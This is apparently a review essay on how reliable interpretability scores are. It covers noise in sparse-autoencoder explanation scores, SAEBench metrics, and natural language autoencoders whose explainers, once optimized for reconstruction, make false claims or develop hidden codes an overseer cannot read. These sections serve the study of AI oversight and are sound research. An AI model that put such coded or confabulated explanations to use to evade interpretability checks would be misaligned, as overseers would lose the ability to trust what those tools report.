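Van der Ben and colleagues aimed for about 250 features from each of two models, Pythia-160M and the Swiss multilingual model Apertus-8B, and changed one part of the scoring pipeline at a time. They took texts from the Pile (the mixed collection on which the SAEs were trained), C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia and GitHub code. For each feature, they randomly drew ten texts from the hundred that activated it most strongly, and did this five times. They also compared Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini as explainers, and rewrote each label three times without changing its meaning. Besides simulation, detection and fuzzing, they used a score called purity, which measures whether the texts that match a label are also the ones that activate the feature most.

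The table gives the ICC for Pythia first and Apertus second.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the texts | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

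Rewording a label shouldn't change its scores, and mostly it didn't, except in fuzzing. The low figures for the source of the texts are partly legitimate, since a feature for code comments should score differently on Wikipedia. Differences between random draws can't be justified this way. One Pythia feature got practically the same label in all five draws, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, yet its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while its detection score was 0.65 every time.

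Van der Ben and colleagues also scored three SAE architectures to compare these influences with the choice of SAE, and split up the variance. For simulation on Pythia-160M, their main text attributes 59% of the variance to the random draw and under 7% to architecture, while their appendix gives 50% and 2%. The draw matters far more than architecture in both sets of figures. But the appendix shares for the five influences add up to about 100%, which leaves nothing for differences between features, so these shares are best read as a comparison of the five influences with each other.

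Simulation scores also seem to have varied for reasons other than bad luck with individual texts. Their average over some 240 Pythia features ranged from −0.12 in one draw to 0.52 in another, although independent luck should largely cancel out over that many features. The five draws had similar averages on Apertus, in the same order. A shared random seed that picked texts of the same rank for every feature could produce this pattern. If so, part of the 59% comes from a fixable detail of the experiment.

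The rankings changed too, so the shift did not affect all features equally. For simulation and detection, the top ten features from two draws had, on average, fewer than one in common, which is close to what chance would give. When only the wording changed, about nine of detection's top ten stayed the same. An auditor who only had time to read the best-explained features would therefore get a nearly new list with each draw.

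For detection, this happens partly because the test is coarse. It uses ten active texts and ten inactive ones with yes-or-no answers, so each verdict moves the score by 0.05. The standard deviation between features within a draw was also only about 0.05, so one changed verdict can move a feature past many others in the ranking.

The evidence on architecture is less clear than the variance shares suggest. Van der Ben and colleagues call all the differences on Apertus small, but their average detection scores there were 0.70 for one architecture, BatchTopK, and 0.62 for the other two, a gap of at least half a standard deviation. However, the same BatchTopK dictionary averaged only 0.62 in their experiment with explainers, so the gap may have come from an unnoticed difference in set-up.

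### SAEBench and a debiasing task

Most comparisons of SAE designs now go through a shared benchmark. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, assembled eight metrics and ran them on more than 200 SAEs, because most earlier work had only checked whether reconstruction improved at a given sparsity. The eight metrics cover the following:

- how well the model still predicts text when the SAE's copy replaces the real activation
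- automated interpretability, in a form close to detection
- sparse probing
- RAVEL, the causal editing test that moves Paris to Japan
- absorption, where a feature such as "starts with S" fails on some words because a more specific feature has taken them over
- unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge of dangerous biology
- spurious correlation removal (SCR)
- targeted probe perturbation (TPP)

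Matryoshka SAEs train the first part of a dictionary to work as a smaller dictionary by itself. They reconstructed activations slightly worse than the best rivals, so researchers who looked only at reconstruction would have passed them over. But in the wider range of tests, they did best on five of the eight metrics, including SCR and TPP.

SCR and TPP grew out of a practical job. A classifier meant to tell professors from nurses may have learned to go by gender. In a method called SHIFT, a person reads through the features that influence the classifier and deletes those that have nothing to do with profession. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned this into an automatic score. They train a classifier on biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse a woman. A separate gender classifier identifies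 the features most associated with gender, and the software sets the top $N$ of them to zero. It then tests the biased classifier on a balanced set of biographies:

$$\text{SCR}=\frac{A_{\text{after}}-A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{unbiased}}-A_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $A$ is accuracy at telling the professions apart, and $A_{\text{unbiased}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained without the gender bias. If deleting the features raises accuracy from 0.60 to 0.74, and the unbiased classifier reaches 0.95, the score is $0.14/0.35=0.4$.

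TPP extends the idea to data without a built-in bias. It uses one classifier for each of several professions and deletes the features most relevant to one profession. If deleting the nurse features lowers the nurse classifier's accuracy by 0.12 and the others' by 0.03 on average, the score for nurses is the difference, 0.09. A high score means the SAE keeps the professions in separate features.

SHIFT originally required someone to recognize the irrelevant features. The 2024 paper used a language model for this step, then made the step optional because scores with and without the model correlated at 0.81 for SHIFT and 0.88 for TPP. SAEBench computes both scores using only the SAE and stored activations. The scores still measure whether deleting a few features removes a concept cleanly, which engineers need to know, but they no longer test whether anyone could find those features by reading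 about them.

### Three tests of the benchmark

SAEBench required its metrics to be deterministic so that others could reproduce a result. That makes it easy to miss how much a result depends on the random seed. Chanin (2026) measured this in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* by scoring the same SAE for Gemma 2 2B five times with different seeds.

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable gap |
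|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one feature, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, one feature, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 features deleted | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 features deleted | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The last column gives the minimum difference in score needed to call two SAEs different with 95% confidence when each is scored once. It equals $2.78\sqrt{2}\,s\approx 3.93\,s$, where $s$ is the standard deviation. The $\sqrt{2}$ accounts for noise in both scores, and 2.78 replaces the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$. For TPP with 50 deletions, the required difference is nearly as large as the score itself.

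The useful range of the automated interpretability score is also narrower than 0.839 makes it appear. SAEBench tests each feature on 14 texts, ten of which are chosen at random. If the feature is inactive on all ten random texts, a scorer that always answers "no" is right 71% of the time.

Chanin next followed four SAEs through 1.5 billion tokens of training. Most scores rose, but SCR and TPP fell for all four SAEs with 50 or more features deleted. With ten features deleted, TPP rose for all four, but SCR fell for the two BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

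Karvonen and colleagues made the same check in 2024 and found that both scores rose on average. The two findings are compatible, because the scores could rise quickly and then decline. The 2024 SAEs trained for only 200 million tokens and reached 85% of their SHIFT score in the first 20 million, whereas Chanin calculated the slopes from 100 million tokens onward. The later decline therefore doesn't imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one, although Chanin suggests it would. In a separate test with ten deletions, an SAE with random weights scored about zero on both metrics.

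The training test assumes that a longer-trained SAE is a better one. But training rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and the experiment with 3,200 artificial features showed that an SAE can reconstruct well and still be far from finding the right features. SCR might fall because long training really does spread gender over more features. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues suggested a similar reason why SCR tends to get worse in larger dictionaries.

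Settling such questions requires SAEs of known quality. Chanin generated artificial activations from 16,384 known directions and trained 35 SAEs on them, using five architectures at seven levels of sparsity. Chanin measured each SAE's true quality as the average cosine similarity between its features and their best-matching known directions, with each direction used only once. The table shows this measure's rank correlation with SCR and TPP.

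| Features deleted | 10 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

With many deletions, better SAEs get lower SCR scores, which supports Chanin's reading of the training curves. SCR with ten deletions tracks SAE quality much better, although a perfect SAE built from the known directions still scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. In three altered versions of the data, the correlation between score and quality ranged from −0.10 to 0.90, but each correlation was calculated from only five SAEs.

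TPP is more puzzling because it agrees best with true quality at 500 deletions, where it declines during real training. At ten deletions it rises during training but doesn't agree with true quality at all. No setting in the table both agrees with true quality and rises during training. Sparse probing did better than either, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.87 when the probe could use 16 features and the SAE had room for at least part of the concept. The artificial data contains no text, so it can't be used to test automated interpretability.

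The four SAEs in the training test were deliberately different, but researchers more often compare small variations on one design. Chanin therefore also trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in a single setting, each from three random seeds. The choice of version explained more than 20% of the variance in only seven of the 34 scores, counting each setting of a metric as a separate score. Noise alone would reach 20% less than once in a thousand times. The rest of the variance came from the training seed and from fluctuations between snapshots.

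Even seven is a generous count, because three of the scores (mean squared error, explained variance and cosine similarity) all measure reconstruction, and a fourth is the share of features that ever fire. The others are two settings of sparse probing with 113 datasets and one part of RAVEL. Automated interpretability fell just short at 16%. The versions may also have been about equally good in every respect except reconstruction, in which case a score that couldn't separate them was correct. But a researcher who tests each version once and picks the highest score couldn't know this.

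Chanin advises against using SCR and TPP at all. The paper *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* still used both in November 2026, six months after the audit.

Dropping SCR and TPP would remove two scores that detect a fault automated interpretability misses, as another of Chanin's experiments shows. Shuffling an SAE's decoder makes each feature write some other feature's direction into the model, so an engineer who changed a feature would get an unrelated effect. Automated interpretability stayed at 0.790 after the shuffle, because it depends only on when features fire. SCR dropped from 0.208 to about zero and TPP from 0.046 to 0.004. The main RAVEL score also fell, from 0.697 to 0.290, and it varies little between runs, so it looks like the better replacement. However, SAEBench's version of RAVEL only works with Gemma 2 2B.

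### Stable averages of unstable scores

Chanin's automated interpretability score of 0.839 is an average over 1,000 features, so its standard deviation of 0.004 doesn't necessarily conflict with the lottery that van der Ben and colleagues describe. If the noise in each feature's score has standard deviation $s$ and is independent of the noise in the others, the noise in the average of $n$ features has standard deviation $s/\sqrt{n}$.

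Chanin drew a new set of 1,000 features for each run, and also repeated the test with the same 1,000 every time. That lowered the standard deviation of the average to 0.002. Working backwards, the noise in a single feature's score is about

$$0.002\times\sqrt{1000}\approx 0.06$$

This figure is rough because it comes from five runs and a rounded standard deviation. It is close to 0.07, the weight of one verdict out of 14. One changed verdict per feature averages out over 1,000 features, but it can easily determine which of two features ranks higher.

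The two papers agree when we compare similar scores. Detection is the closest match to SAEBench's score. Its average over all features stayed between 0.611 and 0.629 across the five draws on Pythia, and between 0.599 and 0.604 on Apertus. The standard deviations of these averages are about 0.007 and 0.002, compared with Chanin's 0.004. In van der Ben and colleagues' data, only the averages for simulation and purity were unstable.

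The average of a detection-style score can be good enough for choosing between dictionaries even when the same data is useless for choosing between features. But the average is repeatable only while everything else stays fixed. On Pythia, average detection ranged from 0.655 to 0.688 depending on the source of the texts. Two papers that use different texts can therefore report average scores for the same SAE that differ by 0.033, about twice the 0.016 gap that counts as reliable within SAEBench.

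### The best of ten equal SAEs

Noise does more damage when people select on it. Suppose a team trains ten SAEs that are all equally good, scores each one once and reports the best. If the noise follows a normal distribution, with density $\varphi$ and cumulative distribution $\Phi$, the winner's expected lead over the true mean, in standard deviations, is

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} 10\,z\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{9}\,dz\approx 1.54$$

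On automated interpretability, the false improvement the team could expect to report is $1.54\times 0.004\approx 0.006$, which hardly matters. On TPP with 50 deletions, it is $1.54\times 0.021\approx 0.032$, about a third of the mean TPP score of 0.094. This is an example of the regressional variant of Goodhart's law.

Selection also undermines significance tests. If the size of the noise is known exactly, an SAE will lead an equally good one by more than 2.77 standard deviations in 2.5% of comparisons. If the first SAE is the highest-scoring of ten, the figure rises to about 14%. Readers therefore can't rely on the test unless they know how many SAEs the team tried.

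The effect is larger for single features, even on the most repeatable scores. With noise of about 0.06 per feature, the highest-scoring of ten equally well-explained features would score almost 0.10 too high. Scoring that feature again with new texts removes the advantage on average, because the new noise did not affect which feature was selected.

For SAEs, the calculation covers only the noise from repeating the test on a finished dictionary, and training adds more noise. For SCR with ten deletions, the training seed accounted for 45% of the variance among the Matryoshka SAEs, while the choice of version accounted for only 9%. A team that keeps the best of ten training runs should therefore expect a larger illusory gain than test noise alone would produce.

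## What happens when an explainer is trained on the score itself?

Training an explainer on its score changes what it writes, whereas picking the best of ten labels only selects from labels already written. After thousands of training steps, the explainer may produce explanations that it would almost never have written at the start.

Early work used the score to select training labels. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, had GPT-4o-mini write 50 labels for each of 2,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, kept the label with the highest simulation score for each neuron, and fine-tuned the explainer on those labels. For one neuron, five candidate labels scored between 0.01 and 0.86, and the best was a list of word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB". This label is probably right, because the texts that most activate the neuron contain those letters in both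 Latin and Cyrillic script, though an over-optimized explainer might well write a similar list. The final labels averaged 0.61, compared with 0.55 for labels written by people. This difference is weak evidence that the final labels are more useful, because Choi and colleagues had selected on the same kind of score.

They also trained their scorer on winning labels, so the explainer and the scorer had begun to adapt to each other. The method that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in May 2026 is designed around this mutual adaptation.

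### From an activation to text and back

The method is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built for several Claude models. An NLA explains one activation at a time instead of one feature. It consists of two language models, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and outputs an activation. With $V$ for the verbalizer, $R$ for the reconstructor and $z$ for the explanation, training minimizes

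$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim V(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\lVert x-R(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

and progress shows up as a rising FVE, which is 1 minus the ratio of this loss to the error of always guessing the mean activation.

The reconstructor $R$ acts as a scorer. At each step, the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation $x$. Each explanation $z$ gets a reward of $-\lVert x-R(z)\rVert^2$, and reinforcement learning makes the above-average ones more likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to rebuild activations from the verbalizer's current explanations.

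Both models begin as copies of the model under study. A raw copy has never met an activation where a token should be, so it writes nonsense. The researchers therefore cut texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 write down what a language model might be thinking about there, with a prompt that they admit "deliberately leads the witness". Training both models on these summaries brings the FVE to 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 0.6–0.8. During the second stage, a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its starting version $V_0$. In outline, the verbalizer maximizes

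$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\lVert x-R(z)\rVert^2\right]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(V(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,V_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far its choice of words has drifted and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting.

No term in this formula depends on whether the text is true. Only the penalty favours readable text, and it does so because the summaries happened to be readable. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object that a successful round trip shows only that a text identifies an activation, which a false description can also do. Similarly, a library shelf mark leads to the right book without describing it.

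### What changed as FVE rose

Anthropic's results are better than one would expect from the formula. The researchers devised five tests in which they knew what an activation should contain, and checked whether the explanations revealed it. Scores improved during training for all three Claude models, although some gains were small. On a classification test, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. In a later test, NLAs helped an AI agent audit a deliberately misaligned model.

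They also looked for a hidden code, meaning information that the reconstructor could extract from the text but a reader could not. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Rewriting them for coherence or cutting them to two or three sentences lowered it much more. But these edits also remove content, so the larger drop isn't clear evidence of a code.

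Other results were worse. In some early runs without the summaries, the explanations became garbled while the FVE kept rising. With the summaries, writing quality still declined steadily. The explanations also contained many verifiably false claims about the text, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat while the FVE improved. For example, when explaining a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage never mentions.

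Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected training to reduce false claims, because deleting a true claim from an explanation hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one. The same experiment showed that false claims related to the text helped reconstruction more than unrelated ones, which may explain why training did not reduce false claims.

### How the wrong king can earn a reward

Suppose that each text mentions one of nine Korean kings, all equally common, and that the activation is a list of nine numbers, with a 1 for the king mentioned and 0 elsewhere. A cautious verbalizer always writes "a Korean king". That is true every time, but the reconstructor's best output is then $\frac{1}{9}$ in every position, which is the mean activation. The average error is $\frac{8}{9}$ and the FVE is 0.

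Now suppose the verbalizer can narrow the king down to a group of three but no further. It writes "King Jungjong" for all three members of Jungjong's group and uses one name for each of the other groups in the same way. The reconstructor learns to answer $\frac{1}{3}$ in three positions, and the error falls to $\frac{2}{3}$:

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{2/3}{8/9}=0.25$$

The explanation is now false two times out of three, yet it scores higher than the true one. "Jungjong, Injong or Myeongjong" would be true every time and score the same 0.25, but it takes more tokens and the reward doesn't favor it. If the verbalizer could tell all nine kings apart, it would reach an FVE of 1 by naming them correctly, or by swapping their names if the reconstructor learned the swap.

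In practice, the reconstructor starts as a language model that already connects "Jungjong" with the right king, which gives the true name an initial advantage. Researchers can test how much of the truthfulness comes from that advantage.

### Starting from false explanations

In the summer of 2026, researchers retrained NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and changed only the starting summaries. In one run, every summary ended with a call to destroy Carthage, after the Roman senator Cato. The verbalizer learned to add the sentence, and reinforcement learning removed it completely within 100 of about 780 steps. Explanations could be at most 150 tokens, and a sentence that is the same for every activation wastes tokens that could help tell activations apart. When Claude worked a love of Carthage into the summaries as metaphors, only 0.6% of explanations still mentioned the city after 200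 steps.

For the most important run, Claude wrote deliberately false summaries. For example, when summarizing an advertisement for a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, it traced them to 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. Once the explainer was trained, Claude Opus 4.8 judged the claims in explanations of 1,000 new texts. A claim counted as "plausible" if it was true of the text, whether or not it described the model's computation.

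| Starting summaries | Final FVE | Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | Plausible claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs reconstruct almost equally well, although one makes about ten times as many plausible claims as the other. Training made the false-start version slightly more truthful and the ordinary version much less truthful.

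The researchers suggest two reasons why mostly false explanations can work so well. A few true fragments may carry most of the information. Even when told to lie, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an NLA started only on the paragraph about the last token reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also vary with the text in a way the reconstructor learns to decode, as with the kings. Both reasons could be true, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

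Qwen2.5-7B is a small and fairly old model, and the researchers used a fifth of the documents that Anthropic had used for it. Larger models may do better. In Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6, which had a lower FVE of 0.61, 64% of claims about themes were true of the text, compared with 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details. These figures also suggest that part of Qwen's decline could come from a change in what the claims are about. If training moves a verbalizer from themes to details, which are more informative but harder to get right, its overall accuracy drops even if it gets no worse at either.

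In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) saw a similar decline when they retrained NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 12B and Apertus 8B. They also tested whether a language model could use the explanations to answer questions about a text. For the text "Alice lent Bob a book", the model was asked who lent the book, once seeing only that text's explanation and once seeing only the explanation of "Bob lent Alice a book". Across many such pairs, the correct answer was initially about 2 to 3 times as probable with the right explanation as with the wrong one. Within a few hundred training steps, the ratio was between 3 and 11.

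The explanations became more informative, but the share of unsupported claims and the number of writing defects also grew. In the finished NLAs, 78–84% of claims had no support in the source text. One text gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the explanation wrongly gives it as "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". The endings of these names seem to approximate "Grizzell".

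Lek and colleagues report correlations of 0.78 to 0.96 between FVE and an index that combines unsupported claims with writing defects. These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, since any two quantities that rise over the same run will correlate. Anthropic, by contrast, found that the rate of false claims stayed flat. The difference may come from the size of the models or from the way of counting, because Lek and colleagues include claims that the text neither supports nor contradicts.

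### Codes that survive a paraphrase

Anthropic's paraphrase test can detect a code that depends on exact wording, but not one that depends on false content. If a verbalizer always writes "geese" for wolves and "wolves" for geese, a paraphrase or a French translation preserves the swap, and the fraction of variance explained (FVE) stays high. Detecting the swap requires a reconstructor that never learned it.

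In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) ran this test on small models with artificial stories, where the correct content of every activation was known. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed false wording that the reconstruction depended on. When Dingeto swapped in a reconstructor that had never seen this verbalizer's output, the share of coded claims that affected reconstruction fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims kept their effect, so the drop did not happen because the new reconstructor was weaker.

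Dingeto didn't find such codes in Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, but found that its reconstruction score hardly depends on individual facts. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims one at a time, and only about 2% of the changes noticeably lowered the score. That figure is a lower bound, because the method also missed much of the content that a control had shown to be present. Dingeto concludes that the score depends mainly on the general gist of an explanation.

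Another experiment appears to contradict this, but the two results are compatible if many details each contribute a little. In July 2026, a researcher replaced all the names, numbers and quotations in an explanation with others of the same kind, and the FVE of a released Anthropic NLA fell by 0.394. Replacing the topics and descriptions of style instead lowered it by only 0.103. A loss of 0.394 spread over ten details is about 0.04 each, which would be below the 0.05 threshold Dingeto used for the 2% figure, although the two scores aren't on quite the same scale. Replacing all the details at once also changes any quotation of the last words, which mattered most in the Qwen experiments.

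### Adding a reward for facts

The July experiment was part of an attempt to repair the reward. On Qwen 3.6 27B, standard training had raised the FVE from 0.185 to 0.413, yet about 90% of specific claims had no support in the text. Ten language models acting as judges preferred the later explanations to the earlier ones only 54.5% of the time, which is within the margin of error of a coin toss. The researcher then added a fact-checking term to the reward:

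$$g=\frac{\text{named details that occur in the source text}}{\text{all named details in the explanation}}$$

An explanation that mentions "Jungjong" and "1519" scores 0.5 if only "1519" appears in the text. After 800 further steps, $g$ had risen from 0.124 to 0.417 and the FVE from 0.413 to 0.419. The judges now preferred the new explanations 83.6% of the time.

The stable FVE is good evidence that false details aren't necessary for reconstruction. The rise in $g$ is less impressive, since $g$ was part of the reward and checks only whether the same string occurs in the text. "Jungjong won the battle" gets a perfect score even if the text says he lost it. A verbalizer could also raise $g$ by naming fewer things or copying more from the text. The judges' preference is better evidence because the judges weren't part of the training, but this is one run on one model.

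Copying is a particular problem for oversight because an overseer already has the text and wants to know what the model represents but hasn't written. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, its NLA explanations mentioned Russian well before the text gave any clear reason to, which led the team to faulty training data. A check against the text could have penalized those mentions of Russian. Lek and colleagues decided against rewarding agreement with the source text because it would pull explanations away from information found only in the activation.

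Flow-NLA changes the reconstruction task because the original task can fail to reward a true and informative explanation. If all activations have length 1, the lowest possible average error for an explanation in the original task is $2-2\lVert\mu\rVert$, where $\mu$ is the mean of the activations that the explanation fits. Suppose four equally likely activations point up, down, left and right. The explanation "horizontal" rules out two of them, but left and right average to zero, just as all four do, so the error stays at 2. Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the explanation, and rewards text that helps to remove the noise. If the noisy copy narrows the candidates to right and up, "horizontal" identifies the activation as right.

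| Model | Unsupported claims, standard NLA | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Writing defects per explanation, standard NLA | Writing defects per explanation, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 1.63 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 1.38 | 0.89 |
| Apertus 8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 1.50 | 0.75 |

Accuracy on classification questions stayed within a point of the standard version. This is an improvement for a reward that still doesn't check whether claims are true, but most claims remain unsupported. Lek and colleagues caution that other differences between the runs may have contributed to the improvement.

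Dingeto rewarded the verbalizer for claims that the reconstruction depended on. The reward went up, but a separate audit of individual claims found no change. The verbalizer had learned to merge and repackage its sentences, which changed the units that the reward counted. Dingeto prefers to train the model under study so that a simple classifier can read chosen facts from its activations, and to leave the explainer's reward unchanged. After this training on the 160-million-parameter Pythia, a new verbalizer stated context words correctly 44% of the time, compared with 6% without the training. The classifier could also flag most false claims, but only those about facts Dingeto had chosen in advance.

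### Rewarding explanations that predict an intervention

An explainer's reward can also come from editing a model's input and checking how the output changes. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for reward models, the networks that grade a chatbot's answers during its training. The explainer sees two answers, along with which one the reward model graded higher, and proposes behaviours that might explain the difference, such as giving ordered steps. Another language model adds the behaviour to the lower-graded answer and removes it from the higher-graded one. The explanation passes if the first edit raises the grade and the second lowers it. The explainer then trains on pairs of passing and failing explanations to make passing explanations more likely.

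On 300 new pairs of answers, this training raised the pass rate for all nine combinations of explainer and reward model, by 5 to 16 points. The largest gain was from 32% to 48%. The reward model stays fixed, so it can't adapt to the explainer, and He and colleagues used a different language model for the edits in the final test. An edit can still change more than it should. Adding ordered steps usually makes an answer longer, so a reward model that favors longer answers would confirm the wrong explanation.

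They also report that a judge who reads the explanation can predict which answer the reward model preferred 92% of the time, up from 74%. This is weaker evidence, because the explainer knew which answer had won and could mention any behaviour found only in that answer. The judge could then guess correctly even if that behaviour hadn't affected the reward model's score.

He and colleagues used the explanations to find suspected biases in the reward models, such as a preference for padding, and retrained the models on examples that counteract them. On a benchmark of such weaknesses, one model improved from 70.2% to 78.7%, compared with 76.2% after training on the same amount of ordinary data. But they didn't try this with explanations from before the preference training, so the gain doesn't show that optimizing the score made the explanations more useful.

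*SAEExplainer* (2026) applies preference training to SAE features, starting from Neuronpedia's labels. One of its tests has a language model write new texts from a label and checks whether they activate the feature. If a feature fires only on groups of animals, the label "animals" should do worse on this test than on random texts, because many of the new texts would mention only a single animal, such as a wolf, and so wouldn't activate the feature.

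### What the reward leaves to the starting point

Training reinforces only the differences between explanations that affect the reward. Rewarding reconstruction favors text that varies with the activation, which is why the line about Carthage disappeared and explanations became more informative. It doesn't favor a true name over a false one that leads to the same reconstruction. Truth and readability come mostly from the summaries, the language model's existing associations between words and activations, and the penalty for drifting from the starting explanations. That penalty is a compromise because it preserves the faults of those explanations along with their virtues.

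The run with false summaries shows that FVE was never a valid measure of truth. The ordinary Qwen run was measured before and after optimization, which the studies of labels didn't do. As training raised the FVE, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6%. This looks like a Goodhart effect, though only for readers who need the details to be right. The rate of false claims stayed flat in Anthropic's runs, so the decline isn't inevitable, at least over training of that length. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still think that with enough optimization, NLA training would probably end in a hidden code.

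## Have the scores influenced which research gets done?

Nobody has measured whether the scores caused researchers to choose particular projects. Papers show which scores researchers competed on, and some of those researchers have since said that they learned little from competing. But people choose projects for many reasons, which they rarely write down. A score's effect is easier to measure when it is used to train an explainer, because training applies a known reward thousands of times and researchers can compare the explainer before and after.

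The best-documented case is the competition to build better SAEs, which peaked in 2024. Researchers mainly compared SAEs on reconstruction at a given sparsity and relied less on explanation scores.

### Three designs in three months

The SAE design that most researchers started from in 2023 trains on the sum of two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i |f_i|$$

Here $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty on activity. The second term is meant to keep the number of active features low, but it also penalizes their strength. If a single feature should have strength 1 and $\lambda=1$, the SAE minimizes $(1-f)^2+f$, which gives $f=\frac{1}{2}$. The SAE finds the right feature but gives it half the right strength, an error researchers call shrinkage.

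In April 2024, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, removed most of this problem. One part of their Gated SAE decides which features are active and another decides how strongly, and the penalty applies only to the first. They measured progress mainly by the loss recovered. If $L$ is the language model's error at predicting text, this is

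$$1-\frac{L_{\text{SAE copy}}-L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{zeros}}-L_{\text{original}}}$$

where the subscripts give what the model receives at the chosen layer: the SAE's copy of the activation, the original, or all zeros.

In June 2024, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty and kept only the $k$ strongest features, a design called TopK. They also objected to loss recovered because it compares the SAE's copies with zeros, which damage a model so badly that even a poor copy looks good. Their largest SAE, with 16 million features, scored 98.2% on this measure for GPT-4. Yet with the SAE's copies in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% as much computing power.

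In July 2024, *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al.) introduced the JumpReLU SAE, which learns a separate threshold for each feature and sets any value below it to zero.

| Design | Main measure, at a given sparsity | Claimed progress | Check on interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated | Loss recovered | Half as many active features for the same result | People rated 342 features; the result was inconclusive |
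| TopK | Reconstruction error | Better than the standard design, comparable to Gated | Word patterns caught over 1.5 times as much of the features' activity as in the standard design, with slightly more false alarms |
| JumpReLU | Rise in the model's prediction error | Better than Gated, at least as good as TopK | People rated 405 features and found the designs similar; automated scores differed slightly |

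These papers treated interpretability more as a minimum requirement than as a target. A new design had to reconstruct better, while its features only had to be no harder to understand. The automated check on JumpReLU was also easy to pass. Gemini Flash wrote a feature's label from a set of texts and then predicted the feature's activity on the same texts, so a label that just listed its examples could score well.

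The field competed on reconstruction even though researchers knew that their main measures were limited. In April, Rajamanoharan and colleagues called them "only imperfect proxies". Gao and colleagues wrote that better reconstruction at a given sparsity was not the end goal. They explained that an SAE with unlimited features could give every possible activation its own feature, which would produce perfect copies with one active feature at a time but reveal nothing about the model. Leo Gao had also led the 2022 study of Goodhart effects in reward models.

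Cost partly explains the choice of measure. Gao and colleagues worried that explanations of features were often too broad. For example, "animals" is too broad for a feature that fires only on plural animal names. Testing for this with GPT-4 was "extremely expensive", so they used a cheaper method that describes a feature as a pattern of words with blanks. They gave this reason in print at the time, so it is better evidence of why they chose the measure than a later recollection would be.

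### What the competitors said afterwards

Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind produced the Gated and JumpReLU designs. In December 2025, the team judged that its work on SAEs would have gone much faster if it had measured success on practical tasks instead of reconstruction and sparsity. In a talk from the same week, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that in early 2024 the team had "some pretty mediocre metrics" but thought "this is a number and we can try to do better". Nanda didn't think the team had learned much in the six months it spent trying. It learned more once it tried SAEs on practical tasks, where they helped find unexpected hypotheses but did worse than simpler methods at detecting known concepts.

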